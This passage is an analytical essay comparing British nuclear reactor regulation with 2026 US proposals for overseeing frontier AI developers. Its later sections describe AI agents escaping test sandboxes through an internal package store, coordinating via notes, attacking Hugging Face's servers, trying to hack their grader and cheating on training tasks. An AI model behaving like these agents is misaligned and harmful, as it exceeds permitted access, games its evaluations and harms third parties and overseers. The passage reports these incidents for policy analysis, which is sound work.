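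The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to those other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes them more loosely as a period before release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

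The designation depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance. The legal website Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created one without a statute in any case.

The government also had means other than the order. Ten days after it, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led to the public losing access altogether. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said this should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire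 to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

By the end of July the framework was close to completion, and *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays Axios's reporting. But on 4 August, hours before the White House briefed the industry, the leading companies had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

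The White House did not publish the final text. An official told Axios that the criteria for covered models and the test methods would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The text was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the British institute because most leading developers are American.

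There is also no public list of participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the August briefing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Attending does not commit a company to anything. The White House largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read it.

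Under the order, a developer can ignore the government's findings and release its model, but whether it can do so in practice is disputed. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary "in name only" because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Conner is hostile to the administration, though he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, reached the same conclusion in June and added that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it.

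Their evidence is two episodes, both from before the framework was final. The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a company that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market will think carefully before refusing a request.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

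The accord gives the government no access to a model and no say over its release. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Several technology leaders, including Microsoft's chief executive, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

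The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Under its wording, the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with undemanding controls could receive a good report if they worked as designed.

Much therefore depends on the standards behind the controls, and the companies are to develop those standards together. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

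### When no compulsory step follows

Reactor design assessment is also voluntary, but vendors have reason to act on its findings because a site licence is compulsory. If ONR objects to a cooling system during the assessment, the vendor knows that the same regulator can later refuse permission to install it. A frontier AI developer that declines voluntary testing may never have to answer such questions.

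| | Design assessment | Testing by the institutes | White House framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | ONR and the environmental regulators | Government specialists | Federal agencies, with the NSA designating models | An auditor working with the company |
| Subject | A complete reactor design | Selected dangerous abilities and safeguards | Cyber ability | The company's own controls |
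| Publication | Regulators' conclusions and most of the vendor's safety case | Some results | Rules and test methods withheld | No common duty to publish audits |
| Compulsory step afterwards | Site licence | None | None in the order, though export controls remain available | None |

Voluntary review can still work when the developer and the public want the same thing. No company wants strangers to hijack its customers' accounts, so it will gladly fix a flaw that a government tester finds. Cooperation is harder when acting on a finding would mean an expensive delay and a rival is about to launch. A developer that expects bad results also has the most reason to avoid review, or to give testers less time and a weaker version of the model. Testers who depend on being invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh verdict.

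Other pressures can partly replace a licence. Customers may ask for test results, courts may hold a company liable for ignoring a warning, and the federal government is investigating several developers under existing consumer law. These pressures work best when outsiders know what the reviewers found. Publication therefore matters more for AI than for reactors, where ONR can act on its findings even if nobody else reads them. The White House nevertheless chose a closed process for AI.

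Supporters of approval doubt that companies will keep cooperating voluntarily. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security" and agreed to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to the lack of regulators to follow up on the declaration, rather than to its contents. He told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that such promises had failed before.

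The American episode shows that a government may use compulsion even when its official scheme is voluntary. An AI developer facing export controls had no published standard to meet, whereas a reactor vendor can read ONR's principles years before it applies for a licence. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that a lasting remedy requires legislation. Congress could legislate without requiring a licence for every frontier model, by limiting the government to a temporary power to restrict a model, with published grounds and a right of appeal.

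### Ball's argument against a licence

In April 2026, before these events, Ball argued for private verification in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, a response to the announcement of Mythos. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He accepts that the danger is real and that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work. He thinks models like Mythos are both weapons and ordinary business software, and that America will benefit from them only if they spread quickly through the economy.

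He therefore rejects nationalisation. A government project might struggle to employ the foreign researchers who make up as much as half of the leading companies' research staff, and taxpayers might refuse to fund the data centres. He also rejects a licensing regime modelled on the FDA, though he thinks it would be somewhat lighter. The risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that he cannot imagine one body understanding them all. He also expects the AI industry and groups that oppose AI to put political pressure on the licensing body. In his view, a licence would be "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology".

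He would start with a national requirement that developers disclose what they know about the most serious risks, and with more money for CAISI to test for threats to national security. Independent private organisations would then inspect the largest developers, much as auditors inspect a company's accounts, to check whether the developers' safeguards match their claims. These inspectors could also answer officials' questions. He names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as early examples.

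Private verification has some advantages over a single agency. Several bodies could specialise, one in biology and another in computer security, and one body's mistaken method would not become the rule for everyone. They can also change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, makes a related case for standards that grow out of industry practice. It concedes that this is slower and messier than a licence, but argues that licensing would become a barrier that protects established companies.

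### How supporters of approval can reply

Supporters of licensing can answer that a licence need not cover every risk. Ball himself singles out cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act on their own for long periods as the most serious categories. An approval agency could review only those dangers and leave biased hiring software and bad medical advice to the regulators that already deal with employment and health. A single agency can also employ many kinds of expert. ONR has specialists for its twenty-two topics, and the FDA has separate centres for drugs, medical devices and animal products.

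This answer is only partly convincing. ONR's topics are diverse, but most concern a few well-understood outcomes, above all a release of radiation. The dangers of a general-purpose model have less in common, and a new danger may fall outside all of the agency's departments. Private verifiers would face the same problem, but a new organisation can start work on a neglected danger without official permission, provided it has funding and the developer gives it access.

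Ball's worry about power looks stronger after the events of June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and eventually extend to the content a model may produce. Conner fears the same abuse, and suggests that an administration operating under secret rules could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

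But Conner draws a different lesson, that Congress should write clear requirements into law and subject any restriction to compulsory disclosure and court review. On this view the danger is unregulated discretion, and a statute that defines the government's power also limits it. Supporters of approval can point to Britain, where ministers decide which reactor designs may enter assessment but ONR makes the safety judgement and publishes it. They can also build on the executive order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that a workable compulsory regime would need a government benchmark for dangerous ability, and the order creates one, at least for hacking.

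A good statute would make favouritism easier to expose and challenge, but it could not remove officials' leverage over companies. A company that loses six months of sales while it waits for a court has already suffered, and officials know it. Ball's objection to licensing therefore remains serious, but the American experience weakens his implied comparison, because the decision was still political without a licence.

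Critics have accused the voluntary framework, like licensing, of protecting incumbents, because the largest companies saw it first. A licence required only for the most expensive models would spare most small developers, but it would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

### California's verifiers, and the problem of choosing one's own

California has begun to put private verification into law by creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The main ideas are in two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Their 2025 drafts set out how each was meant to work, though bills often change before they become law.

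Under the 2025 draft of SB 813, a private organisation could apply to the state's attorney general for permission to certify AI models. It would have to submit a plan explaining how it would judge and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control, and how it would stay independent of the industry. Developers could choose whether to seek a certificate. If someone later sued over an injury or damaged property, having a certificate would help the developer's defence. The organisation could withdraw a certificate from a model that no longer met its standards, and the attorney general could withdraw the organisation's permission to certify.

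The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law. The agency would keep a public register and give people a way to report misconduct. The bill did not itself require developers to commission audits.

SB 813 gives developers more reason to seek review than a purely voluntary scheme does, because a developer that refuses certification loses something valuable. But it can still release the model. The incentive is also weakest for the worst disasters, which could bankrupt the company with or without a certificate. Supporters of approval would prefer to make certification a condition of release. Private bodies could still do the technical work, so private verification can be combined with compulsory approval.

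The more troubling objection is that developers will choose lenient verifiers. If several organisations offer equally useful certificates, a developer has reason to pick the one with the loosest requirements, and an organisation that often refuses certification will lose business. Credit rating agencies, paid by the banks whose securities they rated, gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

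An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can cause leniency. Factories there had to commission pollution audits under this arrangement. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change it for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

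Lenient AI verifiers would be harder to catch, because a judgement about a frontier model is far harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. Approving the verifiers in advance, as SB 813 proposed, would exclude the plainly unfit, but a developer could still look for a lenient one among the rest. The September accord leaves even more to the company. Ball might reply that the groups he names have reputations to protect and would not sell a good report. That may be true of the first few, but it is less likely once certificates become valuable and new firms enter the market. The Gujarat remedy would remove much of the temptation to be lenient, but the state would have to assign the verifiers, check their work and arrange their pay, which would mean building a good part of the agency that Ball wanted to avoid.

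## The case for supervising the developer instead of approving the model

Government approvals and private certificates usually apply to a single model, which a frontier developer may retrain or replace within weeks. The developer itself changes more slowly. From one model to the next, mostly the same people guard the weights, run the tests and decide whether a bad result should delay a launch. Some reformers therefore want a regulator to supervise the company continuously, much as a central bank supervises a large bank, and to put less weight on passing or failing each model.

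### Why look at the company

A low score on a hacking test may reflect the model's ability or testers who gave up after two days. A reviewer can't tell which from the developer's final report alone, but someone who has watched the testing team work for a year often can. In a paper on auditing frontier developers, Brundage et al. (2026) start from this problem, writing that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading companies' safety claims are accurate.

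Some serious risks also arise before there is a finished product to approve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents on hacking tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and that milder incidents of the same kind have happened at other developers, including Anthropic. A licence for public release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. A supervisor who examined how the company isolated its experiments might have prevented it.

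Supervising companies also changes how the law decides whom to cover. In 2025 Dean Ball, who opposes licensing, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed "entity-based regulation", which would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps a billion dollars a year, instead of to any model that took more than a set amount of computing to train. They argued that training computation is becoming a poorer guide to danger, partly because developers now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use. A research budget is harder to disguise and changes less from one model to the next. But a small company may one day build a dangerous model cheaply, and a spending threshold would not cover it.

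California's frontier AI law, SB 53, combines the two approaches. It covers companies that have trained a model with computing power above a set threshold, and imposes its heaviest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What a site licence demands of its holder

Once someone wants to build a reactor, British nuclear regulators assess the company. According to ONR, an applicant for a site licence must show that its site is suitable and that it has the organisational capability to comply with the licence's 36 conditions. It needs enough money, enough competent staff, and managers who actually control the decisions that affect safety. It may hire contractors to design and build the plant, but it must employ people who understand the design well enough to notice when a contractor is wrong.

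Sizewell C in Suffolk shows how separate this test is from the design. The plant copies Hinkley Point C, whose reactor design ONR had confirmed years earlier. But in 2022 ONR withheld the licence because the company had not settled its shareholders' agreement or its ownership of the land, both of which affect who controls the site. ONR was satisfied on almost everything else and granted the licence in May 2024.

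The conditions are standard across licensed sites, and few concern specific equipment. Most require the licensee to make and follow "adequate arrangements" for activities such as training, emergency planning, maintenance, record-keeping, investigating incidents, or changing the plant. The licensee works out the details. ONR can then formally approve an arrangement, after which the licensee may not change it without ONR's agreement. Another condition requires a nuclear safety committee, which advises the licensee on important safety proposals.

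The last condition, on organisational capability, applies for as long as the company holds the licence. It requires the company to assess how any change to its structure or staffing could affect safety before making the change. A licensee that wanted to halve its safety department would first have to show that the remaining staff could do the work. In most countries, an AI developer can dissolve a safety team without asking for permission.

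Inspection would often let ONR object only after a mistake. For steps that change the risk significantly, it therefore imposes legally binding hold points.

### A hold point at Hinkley Point C

EDF's project company received the site licence for Hinkley Point C in November 2012, but the licence did not let it start building the reactors. Under the licence's condition on construction, ONR can require the company to divide the work into stages and can forbid it to start a stage without consent. One of these stages began with the concrete base for the first reactor and the buildings around it.

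The company first had to prepare a safety case for that stage. It had to show that the foundations would bear their loads, including those from an earthquake. It also had to resolve the assessment findings that the earlier design assessment had tied to this point. Its own independent reviewers and nuclear safety committee examined the proposal before it asked ONR for consent.

ONR's inspectors then sampled the safety case and visited the site to see whether the drawings, the workforce and the quality checks were ready. They also considered how the company was run. Earlier inspections had found weaknesses in its oversight of suppliers, which better drawings would not have fixed.

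ONR gave its consent in November 2018, and the concrete followed in December. The company had spent much of the six years since the licence arranging finance, so the interval is a poor measure of how fast the regulator works. The consent covered only that stage, and the company needs further permission before it can load fuel and start the reactor. ONR has continued to inspect the work. Between hold points, it can order improvements, direct the licensee to shut down an operation, or prosecute.

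### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Amodei made the best-known attempt to place outsiders inside an AI developer in a September essay. He argued that companies should slow the improvement of frontier models and, as a first step, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check a company's practices at the level of "nuts and bolts". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

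On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun work. They have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague.

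The evaluators are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment really needs them. The evaluators also work apart from METR's other researchers, who cannot see the team's material.

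METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

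Anthropic has not said that its evaluators can stop a training run or a release. If they think a model is too dangerous, they can warn the managers and then the public, but Anthropic can still release it. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and a harsh report would embarrass it, so publicity may have some effect. But Anthropic chose its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow.

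People also dispute how close this comes to an employee's access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the developers have fallen short of it to protect their intellectual property. The withheld architecture supports his view. Risk assessors need some of the information that companies regard as trade secrets.

### Examiners who answer to the government

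A developer could neither choose nor dismiss an examiner whom the government had placed at the company by law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a system built around such examiners. The government would do most of the checking itself. It would also accredit private verifiers and, in the final phase, assign one to each area of risk.

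The group illustrated the blueprint with *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a year at a developer called Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve federal examiners are stationed there permanently. They see the results of the company's internal tests, reports from the attackers it hires, and records of who raised a concern with whom. They do not approve its research plans or sit in on product decisions. Because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why. Every quarter the company reports how much of its research it has handed over to AI systems, and the examiners file a separate estimate, so that a large difference between the two prompts questions.

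Resident examiners are also part of *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in the United States in November 2026. It appears to be the outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists that outline among the month's events in Congress. The outline gives examiners no right of entry and no power over a model unless Congress turns it into law.

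Other American proposals combine private reviewers with a public power to intervene. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine both the developer and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, which no other federal official could do. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

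The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer, also focuses on the company. It would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the plans can change as the science does.

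A cabinet secretary could restrict a model in an emergency. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to add audits of how much a developer uses AI to build its next models.

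Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits, a lighter form of supervision. It passed shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An annual audit can establish whether a company has kept its promises, provided the auditor can read internal records and question staff. But the company may release several models between audits, and an auditor's report alone does not take a model off the market.

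| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|
| British site licence | The plant, its safety case and the company's records | ONR |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, without customer data, privileged documents or model architecture | Anthropic |
| Resident examiners in *The Frontier Scenario* | Internal test results, attack reports and records of decisions | The company under its own published rules, or the government by emergency order |
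| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and its models, periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer's plan for reducing catastrophic risk | A cabinet secretary, subject to court review |

In the AI proposals, the people who know the company best usually have to persuade someone else to stop it. ONR both inspects a licensee and decides whether to release a hold point, so it can delay work because of its inspectors' doubts, even when there is no emergency.

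### Examiners who side with the company

Supervisors who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. Bank supervision, which Amodei and Americans for Responsible Innovation both cite as a precedent, gives reason to worry about this. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were often afraid to speak up.

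The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and limits how long they may stay at one so that they remain objective. Their presence has not always prevented serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage grew.

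The regulator wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The regulator's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so keeping regulators at a distance does not guarantee their independence either.

The METR team is more exposed to this danger than a federal inspector. AI safety is a small profession, and an evaluator may hope to work for the company one day. Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no stake in it and must not depend on it financially, but these rules don't prevent friendships or shared assumptions. The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects six people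 to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He points out that large banks get teams of examiners who rotate. Evaluators with so little time to spare will have to rely on the company's staff to tell them what matters.

Some safeguards are fairly easy to adopt. Examiners can rotate between companies. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about what they had withheld. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed in June that the law include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which would stop a company from choosing the most lenient one. These measures would reduce the problem, though the New York examiners had legal powers and public salaries and still deferred to the banks.

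### A careful company can still release a dangerous model

A company could still release a dangerous model even if the examiners remained independent and it did everything they asked. Secure weights, honest testers and managers who listen to them cannot make up for unreliable tests. OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers in the world, and its agents still did something it had not intended.

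Supporters of supervision can reply that a well-run company will notice such a failure sooner and correct it faster. That is a good answer where the harm is limited and the developer can withdraw the model, but a poor one if the first failure is catastrophic. It also fails if the developer has published the weights, because inspecting the company can't recall the copies other people hold.

Supervision can also become an inspection of paperwork, because an examiner who cannot judge a model may only check that the company held the meetings and wrote the reports it promised. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling developer couldn't easily game. He complains that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

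In Britain, even a well-run licensee must have its reactor design reviewed and found adequate before building it. If a company skips design assessment, ONR still requires information equivalent to the assessment's detailed third step before it releases the hold point for safety-related construction.

The American blueprint takes a similar view. In its scenario, a second team of federal specialists tests each new frontier model before the company uses it internally and again before release. The company gives 45 days' notice, and the specialists have 30 days to test a version without safeguards, using tests the company has never seen. They get further on hacking tasks than the company's testers did, and the model crosses a danger threshold that the company had placed it just below. The company stops internal use while it repairs its testing and adds safeguards. The scenario is fictional, so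 it isn't evidence that the scheme would work, but it shows that the blueprint does not treat resident examiners as sufficient.

This comes close to approval with a time limit, because the company may not use the model until the tests end but may proceed if the testers find nothing in 30 days. Amodei has also moved towards a combination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, alongside requirements for risk assessment and for testing and auditing.

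Supervision and model review can each reduce the work the other requires and make it more reliable. If examiners know that a developer tests thoroughly, outside specialists can repeat fewer of its tests and concentrate on the doubtful ones. If the specialists keep finding abilities that the developer missed, the examiners learn that its testing team is weak, even if its procedures look good. A regulator could reasonably rely on supervision for a routine update from a developer with a good record. It would still need to test a model that was much more capable than its predecessors, because the developer's record would cover only weaker models.

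## What is being assessed, and when the danger begins

A regulator that wants to test a much more capable model has to wait until someone has trained it. ONR, by contrast, can finish assessing a reactor design from documents, before anyone builds the reactor. If its inspectors discover that two cooling systems share a power supply, the vendor can change the drawings before the flaw puts anyone in danger.

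An AI developer also has documents before training begins, describing the model's structure, the data, the training method and the amount of computing. A reviewer can't tell from them whether the finished model will be able to break into a company's network, or whether it will try. Both depend on what the model learns, so a reviewer has to test for them on a model that has already had much of its training. By then a thief can copy the model's weights, and the developer's staff may be using the model for their own work. If the training involved tools, the model has also been running commands on real computers for weeks.

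Reactor vendors also leave some evidence until later, and ONR accepts that much of it will not exist until manufacturers have finished the detailed design of the equipment or begun testing it. But engineers can test a pump with clean water and a containment building with compressed air before any fuel arrives. Testing how well a sandbox, the isolated computer in which a developer runs a model, holds a highly capable model requires using such a model.

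### The attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the attack its agents had carried out on Hugging Face the month before. An agent here is a copy of a model that uses tools to work through a task. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from an internal package store, and they escaped through it.

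A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent that couldn't reach some files it needed tried to get to the internet through the package store. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of what was happening.

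OpenAI had further warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic disabled the package store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

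The agents were trying to score well on the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found the answer. The program didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

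METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. In its August report, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It also concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what went wrong during training in May and June is therefore mostly OpenAI's own.

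At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped from tests and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. An inspector with a checklist might have caught a misconfigured test, but would probably have passed OpenAI's sandbox, because the agents escaped it through flaws that nobody had known about.

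### What approval at release would have changed

A release licence would not have stopped the research model, because OpenAI would never have applied for one. Under a licensing regime, a regulator might already have approved the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June. But the regulator would have approved the product with its filters and standard instructions. In the July tests, the agents ran without the filters and with other safeguards reduced, because OpenAI wanted to see what the model could do at its most capable. The attack could therefore have happened even if the regulator had been right to approve the product.

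Requiring approval might lead to more tests of models with their safeguards off, because a regulator that wants to know a model's full abilities will ask for those results. A test can itself be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which the operators had disconnected the emergency cooling.

Release approval could still have kept a model with the same tendencies from the public until its developer had shown that the safeguards worked. A regulator could also have made secure testing a condition of applying, or refused an application from a company that had ignored warnings in May. But these powers would have affected the research model only indirectly, through OpenAI's wish to sell other models.

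The developers' existing rules also concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European laws, covers models the company has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further for the most dangerous models. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level while still under development, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. That rule covers the right period, but it applies only once someone has recognised that the model is Critical.

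### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes, a configuration error gave another model in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. During that pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal check.

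OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The research model's bad behaviour also grew during this part of training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a high score, so the training made such behaviour more likely.

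OpenAI writes that the documents would ideally amount to a safety case, a goal it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers did not foresee.

The guidelines describe what the case should contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the technical part into alignment, containment and monitoring. To improve alignment, which here means getting the model to pursue its task as intended, the developer would remove broken tasks from the training data and penalise attempts to cheat. It would also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run must stop. For containment, after a separate safety analysis, the developer would let partly trained copies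 of the model attack the sandboxes and then repair whatever they broke. A monitoring system would watch the agents' actions in real time, and the developer would keep records that nobody could alter.

Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. That rule would not have stopped the tests in June, because the staff on call investigated the warning and advised that the tests could continue.

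Much of this resembles the practice of a British reactor licensee, whose own reviewers and safety committee examine a proposal before construction passes a hold point. But the licensee must then convince ONR as well, while the reviewers in OpenAI's plan all work for the company whose next product depends on the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training on text or any later use of the model.

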